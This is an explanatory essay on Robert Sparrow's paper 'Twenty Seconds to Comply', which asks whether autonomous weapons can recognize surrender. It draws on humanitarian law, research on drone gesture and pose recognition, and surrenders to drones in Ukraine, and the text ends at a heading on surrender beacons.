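# Twenty Seconds to Comply: Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapons and the Recognition of Surrender

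## What the paper asks and how surrender protects a soldier

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), by Robert Sparrow, is a philosophical paper about autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and about the soldiers who may try to surrender to them. Its title comes from a scene in Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987). A corporation with a contract to run Detroit's police shows its executives a robot called ED-209, and an executive named Kinney plays the suspect by pointing a pistol at it. According to Filmsite's plot summary, the robot tells him, "Please put down your weapon. You have 20 seconds to comply." Kinney throws the gun on the floor, but the robot steps forward, warns him that he now has 15 seconds, counts down and shoots him dead.

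Filmsite attributes the killing to a malfunction. The magazine MovieMaker specifies that ED-209 does not detect Kinney dropping the gun. On that reading, the robot has a tolerable rule, to fire only on a man who keeps hold of his weapon, but fails to detect that he has let go. Sparrow leaves the reader to draw the obvious parallel with surrender. He credits the film for his title in the author's note but never discusses the scene. His subject is war, where the rules differ from those of an arrest. Soldiers generally have no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they attack.

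### What an autonomous weapon is

Sparrow follows the US Department of Defense in defining an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. His example of an AWS that already existed is the Mk 60 CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo"), an American antisubmarine mine that, once laid, could attack an enemy submarine without anyone choosing that target. He says only that CAPTOR "arguably" counts, which is fair because the definition doesn't specify how much choosing a weapon has to do.

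Governments have not agreed on this or any other definition in international discussions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The Pentagon wrote this one in 2012 and kept it when it revised the directive in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). It may still change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Sparrow's argument would survive most redrafting, because it rests on one feature of these weapons, which is that no human needs to look at the target again between release and strike.

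### The rules on surrender

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, rests on a rule of distinction, under which armed forces may attack only legitimate military targets. An enemy soldier is normally a legitimate target, but not when he is *hors de combat* ("out of combat"). Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a soldier is *hors de combat* if he is in the enemy's power, if wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself, or if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". He keeps this protection only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Sparrow deals only with surrender.

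Two phrases in Article 41 matter most when the attacker is a machine. One is "should be recognized", which extends protection beyond people the attacker recognizes as out of combat to those he should, in the circumstances, have recognized. An attacker who missed raised hands therefore has no excuse if he should have seen them. But the phrase leaves the standard open, which could be what the machine's own sensors were able to detect or what a competent soldier in the same spot would have noticed, and those may be very different.

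The other phrase, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", requires a soldier to show that he wants to surrender. A soldier who merely stops firing in the hope that the enemy will overlook him has not surrendered.

Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, reviewed treaties and military manuals and found that nearly all of them forbid attacks on people who have surrendered, but few define a valid surrender. He proposes a three-stage test for land warfare. First, the person must perform a positive act that clearly shows he no longer intends to take part in hostilities. Second, it must be reasonable, in the circumstances at the time, to expect the opposing force to discern the offer of surrender. Third, the person must submit unconditionally to his captor's authority. The second stage again raises the question of whose perception counts, but it also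 suggests a way to approach it. The opposing force includes the commander who decided to send a machine with poor perception, so one can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

Article 40 concerns quarter, an old word for sparing the life of a defeated enemy. It prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, and conducting hostilities on that basis. Because the third prohibition covers how a force fights as well as what it is ordered to do, Sparrow later has to ask whether sending out a weapon that cannot recognize surrender comes too close to denying quarter.

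These rules also bind those who are not parties to the Protocol. In its study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat as a rule for both civil wars and wars between states, and Buchan accepts that finding. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a breach a war crime.

### How soldiers surrender, and why armies accept it

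There is no set procedure for surrendering on land. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) quotes the standard commentary on the Protocol, which says that a soldier who wants to stop fighting generally lays down his weapons and raises his hands. If the enemy surprises him, he may raise his hands while still carrying weapons, and this also counts as surrender. Because he may still be holding a rifle, a surrendering soldier can look for a second or two like one who is still fighting.

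Even the white flag's meaning is less clear than most civilians suppose. The ICRC includes it in its definition of surrender, along with raised hands and discarded weapons. But Jasutis and colleagues report that several states reject that reading because the flag traditionally signals a wish to talk. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers walked forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. Accounts of the incident conflict, but apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. The British soldiers were trained and close enough to walk over, and they still misread the situation.

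Combatants who lay down their arms become prisoners of war, with the fuller rights of that status, only when they come into the enemy's power. Until then, Article 41's ban on attacking people who are hors de combat protects them, as the lawyer Michael Cottier explains in a commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network. A soldier surrendering to an autonomous weapon would be in this position, with his hands up and nobody yet there to take him into custody.

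Some states set tight limits on this protection. On the American view, an offer of surrender protects a soldier only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of an antiaircraft crew who fire on one plane and raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second pilot cannot land and take them prisoner. A machine that cannot take prisoners is always in something like that pilot's position, and an army might conclude that nobody can surrender to it. Sparrow discusses only in passing how a machine could accept surrender, but he does not think that its inability to take prisoners removes the need for it to recognize surrender.

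Surrender most obviously spares the people who give up, but Sparrow puts more weight on the soldiers it saves on the winning side, who would have died had the fight gone on. This gives an army a selfish reason to honour surrender, even if its commanders care nothing for the enemy. Buchan reaches the same conclusion by considering what would happen without this protection. Soldiers with no guarantee of safety would have no incentive to stop fighting, and battles would become fights to the death. He also argues that the rule satisfies both of the principles on which IHL rests, because killing people who no longer pose a threat is neither militarily necessary nor humane.

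The general duty to spare those who surrender is also fairly recent. By Buchan's account, the Greek code of honour gave surrendering soldiers no protection, and Roman commanders could do as they liked with people who gave themselves up. Medieval knights owed one another quarter, but the duty did not extend to common soldiers or non-Christians, and it lapsed when an army stormed a city that had refused to yield. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to Union forces in 1863, forbade them to refuse quarter, and by about 1900 most writers on the subject accepted that custom bound every army to the same rule.

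This protection depends on soldiers believing the signal. Article 37 of the Protocol protects that belief by making it unlawful to kill, injure or capture an enemy through perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to think that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray his trust. Feigned surrender is one of the article's examples. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain lawful because they do not exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

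When people fake surrender, the harm falls largely on those who try to surrender next. In Iraq in 2003, fighters pretended to surrender and then opened fire on US Marines in at least two ambushes. Afterwards, Jasutis and colleagues write, American soldiers were far more likely to shoot Iraqis who got the surrender procedure wrong. They also describe Sri Lanka in 2001, where the army was reporting many dead Tamil Tiger rebels and very few prisoners. The army's chief said that the Tigers hid suicide bombers among people giving themselves up, so few of his men would risk taking a Tiger alive. He had an interest in giving that explanation, but the case still shows how readily an army that has met with perfidy, or says it has, will stop honouring surrender.

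### Sparrow's question and his answer

Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University in Australia and a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. By 2015 there was already a large debate over autonomous weapons, much of it about whether a machine could tell civilians from soldiers or judge when the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. Surrender had received very little attention in print. Sparrow knew of an article by Gary Marchant and colleagues and a 2006 piece by Lieutenant Colonel Marcus Fielding in the *Australian Army Journal* that both mentioned the problem. The ethicist George Lucas told him that people in American military circles had raised it from the beginning. But as far as Sparrow knew, nobody had yet examined its ethics in depth.

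Sparrow asks whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapon systems (AWS) that cannot reliably recognize surrender. To keep this question separate from the familiar dispute about civilians, he assumes that in at least some settings AWS can already distinguish military from civilian objects with high accuracy. He thought existing systems could easily tell a tank from a car or a truck, and in submarine warfare or raids on air defences there may be nothing civilian nearby to hit. He allows, though, that it may be many years before robots can pick out insurgents in a city.

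In just war theory, on which Sparrow draws, soldiers who stop fighting and signal surrender acquire the moral status of non-combatants. The principle of distinction therefore requires an attacker to keep track of what enemies are doing, as well as identify them. A weapon that identifies tanks perfectly may still attack one whose crew it has become wrong to kill, because a tank still looks like a tank after its crew gives up.

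Sparrow thinks a weapon's inability to detect surrender need not make its use wrong if the target has little time to surrender between the weapon's release and its impact. He calls this keeping the weapon on a tight leash. If the weapon is on a long leash, meaning it roams for a long time or chooses from a wide range of targets, he expects its use to remain controversial, and he admits that he has not made up his own mind.

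Sparrow's position is restrained for a founder of an arms control group. He thinks surrender will be hard for machines to recognize, perhaps for several decades from 2015, but he sees no reason in principle why they could never do it, since humans can. He cites the Protocol to show how widely people accept the duty to spare those who surrender, and leaves it to lawyers to decide whether any particular use of an AWS would break the law.

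Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon that could not recognize surrender might still be ethical to use against aircraft in flight or submarines under water, where the question of surrender seldom arises. This argument addresses only the objection about surrender, and he notes that other ethical concerns, which he takes up in separate papers, might still count against the same weapon.

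## Why surrender is hard for a machine to recognize

Ground troops can and do surrender, and Sparrow expects machines to have trouble recognizing when they do. A machine has to see what people are doing and work out what they mean by it. Because soldiers sometimes fake surrender, it also has to judge whether the surrender is genuine.

### Seeing what people are doing

Identifying a soldier can be fairly simple. Sparrow suggests that a machine could count as an enemy soldier any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. The rule is crude, and a farmer with a shotgun would also satisfy it, but a machine can apply it while knowing very little about a person. The rule can miss a surrender, though, because a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet and raised his hands still fits it.

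To spare someone who is surrendering, the machine has to detect that he has let go of his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. It has to recognize these actions through smoke, fog and bad light. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that even the most sophisticated computer vision could not yet recognize objects robustly, in real time and natural light, from a moving platform. Recognizing actions was harder still.

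### Reading intentions

Signals of surrender also vary between countries and between kinds of military unit, and two armies may disagree about what the conventions are. Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make it so plain that anyone who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

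Sparrow thinks surrender is partly "performative", a term he takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A performative utterance does the thing it describes, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". In the same way, a soldier surrenders by raising his hands, rather than reporting a surrender that has already happened in his head. The act makes him an illegitimate target. Like a promise, it works only under certain conditions, most obviously that he really means to stop fighting. And since surrender places a duty on the enemy, he has to signal it in a way that leaves the enemy no excuse for missing it. Muttering to a friend that he has had enough puts no one under any obligation, even if he intends to stop fighting.

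People are very good at working out what other people intend. Sparrow attributes this to millennia of primate evolution, in which it was useful to know what others were about to do. He expects it to be extremely hard to build a machine that is nearly as good at this.

### The unit that surrenders twice

Perfidy makes the problem worse because a false surrender looks like a real one. Sparrow imagines a unit that signals surrender to an autonomous weapon and opens fire as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack. He grants that a machine could plausibly recognize this as perfidy. But suppose the unit signals surrender again when the weapon is about to attack it a second time.

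If soldiers signal surrender, then shoot, then signal again, a weapon that holds its fire may be letting the enemy switch it off at will, but one that attacks may kill people who are now surrendering sincerely. Sparrow says that to attack rightly, one would have to be extremely confident that the soldiers intended the first signal as a false surrender and that they are doing the same again. The fact that they shot after the first signal doesn't prove either. They may have meant something else by it, or some of them may have been surrendering while others fought on, as apparently happened at Goose Green. Even soldiers who faked the first surrender may have been beaten by the time they signal again, and may then be surrendering sincerely.

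If a weapon could not recognize perfidy at all, its targets could fake surrender whenever they were vulnerable and resume fighting once it had moved on. Human soldiers who survive such a trick can report it, but a weapon leaves no evidence if it records nothing or if the enemy destroys it before it can transmit its footage. Those responsible may then go unpunished.

Sparrow credits a further complication to Shane Dunn of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Soldiers who surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners save their lives and give up very little. If no human troops are near enough to collect them, Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. That would not be perfidy, but it would look much the same to the other side, and armies might start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

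### Is a clear gesture enough?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics of these weapons, among whom he counts Sparrow, set a harder standard for machines than the law does. Many of them assume that an attacker must work out what the enemy intends. But Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the soldier must make that intention clear. Wood says the attacker has no duty to "divine the secret intentions" of the enemy. A machine needs only to detect the recognized ways of surrendering, such as laying down arms and raising one's hands.

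This seems right as an answer to the demand for mind-reading, and Sparrow's own analysis supports it. If a surrendering soldier is trying to be unmistakable, the observer has to guess less. Much of the argument from context then reduces to the argument from perception.

Wood's answer on perfidy is less complete. He says that recognized gestures of surrender either leave a soldier unable to do harm or accompany acts that do, and that a soldier who keeps fighting while waving a white flag gets no automatic protection. This covers someone who shoots while waving the flag, but not someone who feigns surrender until the machine leaves.

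A better reply for him is that Article 41 does not oblige an army to detect a fake surrender. A weapon that held its fire after every clear gesture of surrender, until the soldier committed a hostile act, would be easy to trick, but it would not kill people who had surrendered. Perfidy would then be a problem mainly for the army that owns the weapon. However, no army will put up for long with a weapon that any enemy can stop by raising his hands. If the army responds by setting the weapon to discount the gesture, as American soldiers in Iraq came to distrust surrenders after the ambushes of 2003, the weapon will attack soldiers who are sincerely surrendering, which is the problem Sparrow raised.

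A machine can also miss unconventional signals. Wood counts the white flag as a sign of surrender, though states disagree about its meaning. A machine that looked for raised hands together with dropped weapons would miss a surprised soldier who surrenders while still holding his rifle. Aircraft can signal surrender by waggling their wings and ships by lowering their flags, but Wood concedes that visual signals are often outdated when the sides fight from beyond the horizon. He says crews can use open radio channels instead, but this helps only if the weapon, or someone in charge of it, is monitoring them.

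A soldier trying to surrender may have a broken arm, or his army may have taught him a different sign. Human troops might understand him while a machine finds no match in its list of gestures. Buchan's test is whether one could reasonably expect the opposing force to discern the offer. One could expect that of human troops here, even if Wood were to reply that the soldier has not expressed himself clearly. Wood has shown that a machine need not read minds, but has not shown that a short list of gestures is enough.

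### What machines can do

Wood also says that machines can reliably recognize such gestures and that some weapons already do, giving South Korean sentry guns as his example. According to the 2015 articles he cites from BBC Future and Lawfare, the guns could issue spoken warnings, demand surrender and recognize several signs of it. Wood gives no accuracy figures, and the claims are eleven years old. A sentry gun also stays in one place and watches the same stretch of ground, which makes its task much easier than a drone's.

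Nobody appears to have published a test of how well any machine recognizes surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists "basic signs of surrender" among the things AI might identify, but its worked example is an algorithm that finds the markings on a military hospital's tents and trucks. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose training a model on drone footage to pick out surrendering and wounded people by their posture, but report no results. Armies may have run private tests, but the nearest public evidence comes from drones that track people's bodies, respond to hand signals or look for casualties.

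Body tracking is the most basic of these skills, since a machine that cannot locate a person's arms cannot tell whether he has raised them. Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026), in *FlyPose*, built a system that finds people in a drone's video and marks 17 points on each body, including the wrists and elbows. It takes about 20 milliseconds per image on a computer aboard the drone and is designed for heights of up to 40 metres. They tested it on UAV-Human, a collection of drone footage. According to *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025), the footage shows 119 people performing 155 actions in town and country, by day and night. The onboard version scored 65.8 out of 100. A larger version, which the team could not run on the drone's computer, scored 73.2, compared with an earlier published figure of 56.9. The score combines strict and lenient tolerances for the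 position of each point, so it is not the percentage of poses the system got right.

The part of the system that finds people often missed an extended arm when it viewed someone from above, or mistook a background object for an arm. The system was less reliable with thermal images, and it struggled with people who stood close together or blended into the background. These weaknesses matter in war because soldiers wear camouflage, fight at night and often surrender in groups.

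Reported accuracy is higher for hand-signal systems. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) gives an overall accuracy of 96.1%, falling to almost 90% at five metres. Such figures depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test, as Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026) found with their own system in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*. They used seven hand gestures, a small indoor drone and a single operator, who stood about 0.85 metres away during the flight test. When they trained and tested the software on images from the same recording session, it was right 99.7% of the time in their reference conditions. Accuracy averaged 91.0% on sessions the software had not seen and fell to 85.0% in flight, where it recognized one of the seven gestures in only a third of the images. Taking a majority vote over all the images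 from each attempt raised the in-flight figure to 90.5%.

The near-perfect result came from testing the software on images almost identical to those it was trained on. In *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, Varga (2026) found a similar flaw in a 2021 system meant to let people in distress signal to a drone. Its designers reported more than 99% accuracy on ten gestures, but they had filmed only six people and put images of all six in both the training data and the test data. The result therefore doesn't measure how well the system would recognize gestures from someone it wasn't trained on, as a surrendering soldier would almost always be.

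Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, came closer to battlefield conditions. They filmed cadets from a drone as the cadets crawled, ran, limped, collapsed, or pretended to have an arm or head injury. From video alone, their software identified the right action 71.4% of the time. Adding data from sensors strapped to the cadets' chests raised the best result to 85.7%, but an attacker cannot expect enemy soldiers to wear them. Nearly all the reported scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a very small test set. The software struggled most with arm and head injuries. Its main visual cue for a head injury was a hand raised over the head, which resembles a gesture of surrender, though a machine that confused the two might still hold its fire.

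Software has already had trouble telling similar actions apart. For *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images*, Arai, Iwata and colleagues (2023) had people act out a disaster in a city. Their software found more than 80% of cases when a person's condition produced distinctive actions, but only about half when the actions looked alike.

Sparrow forecast that recognizing surrender would remain difficult for "perhaps the next several decades". Part of his case is already out of date, because a drone can now track human bodies in real time as it flies, though not yet robustly. Several decades looks too long for an obvious gesture seen close up and in good light. Several of these systems are also small enough to run on a laptop or a drone's own computer, and their makers had little training data, so they are a poor guide to the best a rich army could build. But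 none of the researchers tested their systems on frightened people under fire, and accuracy tended to fall as the tests became more realistic. The forecast may still prove right for that setting, and only a direct test could settle it.

### The wounded and the powerless

Wood's point about clear expression does not help with the wounded, whom Article 41 also protects, because an unconscious man expresses nothing. For them, he argues that the duty to recognize such people depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they shoot. A helicopter crew supporting them from the air usually cannot, and the law does not require them to. Wood draws on the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. He adds that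 a wound alone does not protect anyone, so a badly hurt soldier who goes on shooting remains a target.

Wood says the standard for an autonomous weapon will depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. In Wood's view, a weapon's limitations restrict where a commander may use it and excuse nobody, including an army that fits poor cameras. For example, a weapon that cannot recognize incapacitated people might be fit only for single strikes, in which it could not go on to kill the people it had just wounded.

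Recognizing the wounded may be even harder than recognizing surrender. A man lying still on the ground could be dead or unconscious, but Hinck and colleagues warn that a machine would have to tell the wounded from soldiers lying in wait. In the test by Ahmad and colleagues, the software recognized every collapse, but the cadets fell while it was monitoring them. A weapon that arrived a minute later would have to classify a person already on the ground without having detected the fall.

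The article's protection also extends to anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", which most readers take to mean prisoners. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Nathan Wood, 2021) argues that it could cover many more people. Its main example, Tanker, takes place in the Gulf War of 1991. A brigade of Coalition tanks, far from any civilians or friendly troops, comes across a platoon of Iraqi foot soldiers. The Iraqis have rifles but nothing that could damage a tank, and no apparent means of calling for help. They are healthy and have not offered to surrender. The paper argues that they are nevertheless out of combat, because nothing they do can affect the tanks, and that the crews may disarm them, capture them or drive past, but may not simply kill them.

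In a second version, Tanker with Trooper, Coalition foot soldiers accompany the tanks. The Iraqis are now even more outmatched, but they can shoot the foot soldiers, so they are in combat and the tanks may fire on them. Umbrello and Wood conclude that a soldier is out of combat only if he is powerless, meaning that he can do his enemy no harm, and that being defenceless is not enough.

They then replace the tanks with an autonomous Reaper drone sent to kill an insurgent leader. If it passes over a company of heavily armed fighters isolated in the hills, who cannot harm it, those fighters are arguably out of combat. If the same drone is escorting a team of Navy SEALs, whom the fighters could kill, the fighters are legitimate targets. Since the same people can gain or lose protection depending on who else is on the battlefield, a machine could not rely on a fixed list of protected categories.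 Umbrello and Wood therefore want commanders to keep control of how their weapons classify the enemy.

They accept that reasonable people may disagree about Tanker, and that their argument fails if the crews have any doubt that the Iraqis are harmless. They also admit that they have no direct answer to the case of a supply train far behind the front, which everyone agrees an army may attack even though its passengers may be just as helpless. They claim that the law requires machines to make these judgments, but they do not suppose that machines could do so in 2021.

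By 2026 Wood had turned against the broad reading. He now argues that no enemy is defenceless until he is detained or incapacitated, because even an unarmed man can kill, and he can still choose to fight on however great the firepower against him. This does not fully answer Tanker, where the Iraqis could choose to fight on and still achieve nothing. But it would make a machine's task much simpler, since the machine would no longer have to work out who on the battlefield could harm whom. The narrower reading is also easier to reconcile with how armies fight. A drone has no crew to protect, so if it flew alone beyond rifle range, the broad reading would forbid it to attack almost any infantry it met, and it is hard to imagine an army accepting that.

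## How reliable recognition must be and whether the need for it can be avoided

Human soldiers also sometimes fail to recognize surrender. If machines made this mistake no more often than soldiers do, it isn't obvious that an army would be wrong to use them. Sparrow uses "reliable surrender recognition" to mean recognition accurate enough to remove the ethical problems caused by a machine's failure to detect surrender. He then asks how accurate it would have to be.

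### Three possible standards

The lowest standard Sparrow considers, the empirical standard of human warfighters, is the one soldiers actually meet in the field. But soldiers are sometimes negligent, and some do not check. His reasonable expectation standard would require a machine to do about as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered before they attack. The standard of perfection demands close to 100 percent accuracy. It cannot demand exactly 100 percent, because even a machine that has never failed may fail later, so nobody could show that a machine had reached it.

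The argument for requiring perfect recognition separates duty from blame. Suppose a careful soldier kills a man whose raised hands he could not see through the smoke. Few people would condemn him, but one can still hold that he had a duty never to attack anyone who had surrendered, and that his care only excuses his failure to meet it. Human senses and minds are limited, so it may be pointless to ask more of him. Sparrow sees no obvious upper limit on how well a machine could recognize objects or intentions, and so no reason to base the standard on human performance. This is rather optimistic about machines, since smoke blocks cameras too and no sensor can detect an intention that a soldier has not shown.

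Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, should favour the empirical standard, because machines that did better than soldiers in the same role would kill fewer people who had surrendered. Sparrow thinks deontologists, who believe that people have rights and duties that better overall results do not override, should insist at least on reasonable expectation, since an army owes a surrendering enemy as much when it sends a robot as when it sends a soldier. They may also be drawn to the standard of perfection, because someone who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked. Sparrow does not choose between the standards, leaving that to a wider debate about how ethically robots should perform.

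The phrase "in the same role" matters to the consequentialist argument. If an army uses cheap robots in places where it would never have risked soldiers, more surrendering people may die even though each robot makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

### Are soldiers a good benchmark?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the empirical standard, though he applies it to sparing civilians and not specifically to surrender. Trabucco and Heller summarize his six reasons for optimism in *Beyond the Ban*. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can gather more information before shooting, even if it risks being destroyed. It will eventually have better sensors than human eyes, and it feels no hatred, fear or exhaustion. People in combat tend to disregard evidence that conflicts with their expectations, which a robot need not do. It can also combine information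 from more sources more quickly. A robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes. Arkin thinks the human record is so dismal that using such robots could become a moral requirement.

The point about self-preservation is the most relevant to surrender. A robot could wait a few more seconds to see whether a man is putting his rifle down, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot. But it would wait only if its owners were willing to lose robots that way.

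Trabucco and Heller complain that both sides of the debate compare machines with soldiers but hardly study the soldiers. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. In Afghanistan, American soldiers mistook the sickles of a group of women and girls cutting grass for guns. The women were carrying the grass in their headscarves, and the soldiers took them for men because their heads were bare. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. In experiments, people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

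Trabucco and Heller argue from this evidence that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers in at least some situations, though they admit that machine judgment still lags behind. They discuss surrender only briefly, saying that a machine only has to recognize actions such as throwing up one's hands, and that machines will be able to do so if they can't already. They offer no test of this. The closest figure they give is the almost 95 percent accuracy of a security system that identifies weapons on people walking through a doorway.

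They also do not estimate how often soldiers miss a surrender, which someone must know to apply the empirical standard. The rate would depend on which soldiers were measured, since a drone that matched a helicopter crew could still be much worse at recognizing surrender than infantry in a trench. Sparrow expected that machines might take some time to reach even this lowest standard, so he considered four ways an army might avoid needing them to recognize surrender.

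### Asking a human first

An army could require its weapons to get a person's permission before attacking, so that the person could look for signs of surrender instead of the machine. Some proposals require permission only in difficult cases, but Sparrow objects that a machine may wrongly classify a surrendering soldier as a legitimate target and attack without asking. To prevent this, the machine would have to ask before every attack. It could then no longer fight when communications failed or when events moved too fast for human decisions, and these situations are two of the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. It would also not count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

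The war in Ukraine has shown that people can recognize surrender through a drone's camera. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme helps Russian soldiers surrender, and in December 2022 the General Staff published a video explaining how to do so with a quadcopter, according to Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022). Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone* reports that the idea came from a successful unplanned surrender.

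A soldier contacts the programme, receives a place and time, and waits there for the drone. He raises both hands and keeps the drone in sight. The operator moves it up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it at walking pace towards Ukrainian positions while he follows. Ukraine's National Resistance Center instructs him to wait for another drone if the battery runs out. Because the two sides agree on the signal beforehand, the operator has much less to interpret than he would during a fight.

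The number of people who have surrendered this way is uncertain. By February 2023 the programme had received 1.2 million inquiries, but a Ukrainian video had confirmed only one successful surrender to a drone, according to Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). The trade blog DroneXL later put the number of drone-guided surrenders at more than 4,000, without giving a source.

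Other surrenders were less orderly. Business Insider's *Video shows a Russian soldier surrendering by following written instructions* (2024) describes footage of a soldier crouching by a wrecked vehicle with his hands raised. A drone drops him a note with instructions to "follow the bird across the field". In July 2026, Ukraine's 425th Skelya regiment reported that three Russians near Pokrovsk had followed a loudspeaker drone to the regiment's positions, according to 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026).

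The first well-known surrender to ground robots took place in Kharkiv region. Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced it on July 9, 2025. The brigade had attacked with explosive drones and ground robots, and another robot was approaching the Russians' ruined dugout when they held up a piece of cardboard saying that they wanted to surrender. A machine that looked only for raised hands would have missed this message. The Ukrainians saw it through a drone's camera and used aerial drones to guide the two survivors to their lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* adds that infantry entered the position only after the surrender.

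Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko report in *'Robots don't bleed'* that the pilot was miles from the front. They found the unit's claim to a historic first hard to corroborate. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told them that a human must always make the final decision.

This surrender could easily be counted twice. President Zelensky publicized it again in April 2026, as Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) points out. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes 17 Russians surrendering to the same brigade after a robot broadcast a demand that they surrender or die. That may have been a separate operation or a confused account of this one.

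On January 27, 2026, the manufacturer DevDroid reported that one of its armed ground robots had captured three Russians. They approached it one at a time, took off their gear and lay on the ground. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, describes it as remotely operated. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* also says a person piloted the robot, and places the surrender near Lyman. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that unmanned systems had led more than 100 Russians to lay down their arms that winter, though that figure could include people who surrendered to soldiers.

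A much larger surrender in autumn 2026 was different. Ukraine said that it captured more than 250 Russians in Operation Vivaldi, during which it landed armed robots behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. But *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video in which human guards lead the prisoners away. A Ukrainian officer told NV, in *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), that the units gave up because they were surrounded and starving.

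In every surrender to a drone or ground robot that has been described in any detail, a person appears to have been watching and deciding. No report shows a weapon recognizing surrender on its own. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian units and their suppliers, who have little reason to publish footage of surrenders that an operator missed or ignored, so it shows that people can surrender to these machines, but not how often such attempts succeed.

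The war has also shown the drawbacks of relying on remote operators. Most ground robots still need a constant link to an operator, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). The enemy can jam a radio link, while a fibre-optic cable limits the robot's range and can break. Ukrainian developers want one operator to oversee whole fleets of robots, Defense One reports. Even if the operator still had to approve each attack, they would have less time to check whether anyone was surrendering.

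### Limiting what the weapon attacks

John Canning, an influential figure in the early American debate, wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to certain targets or certain kinds of ammunition. Under the strictest version, they would attack only other unmanned machines. Sparrow accepts that this would remove the problem, provided the weapons could tell a robotic tank from a crewed one. But he thinks armies would have little reason to develop weapons that could fight only each other.

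An army could instead let its weapons attack only units that are firing, since those have clearly not surrendered. Enemy soldiers would quickly learn to stop shooting when such a weapon came near. This would not be perfidy, because they would be trying to escape notice without claiming any protection. A weapon that stopped enemy fire just by circling overhead would be useful, but it could not attack troops who were moving into position.

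Canning's favourite idea was for robots to attack weapons and spare the people holding them, for instance by sawing through soldiers' rifles with diamond-tipped blades. Sparrow doubts that this is practical. Anything powerful enough to disable a tank's cannon may kill the crew, and an attack on a ship's guns may endanger everyone aboard. Supposedly non-lethal weapons can also kill, as when a rubber bullet hits someone in the temple. Sparrow concludes that limiting robots to attacking weapons or using non-lethal force would reduce the danger to people who have surrendered but would not remove the duty not to attack them. Someone who accepts the empirical standard could reply that a lower death toll is what matters.

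Trabucco and Heller propose letting machines choose targets only from categories that are legitimate "without question", which they say would essentially guarantee respect for distinction. It would not guarantee that machines respect surrender, because a tank stops being a legitimate target once its crew surrenders.

### Surrender beacons

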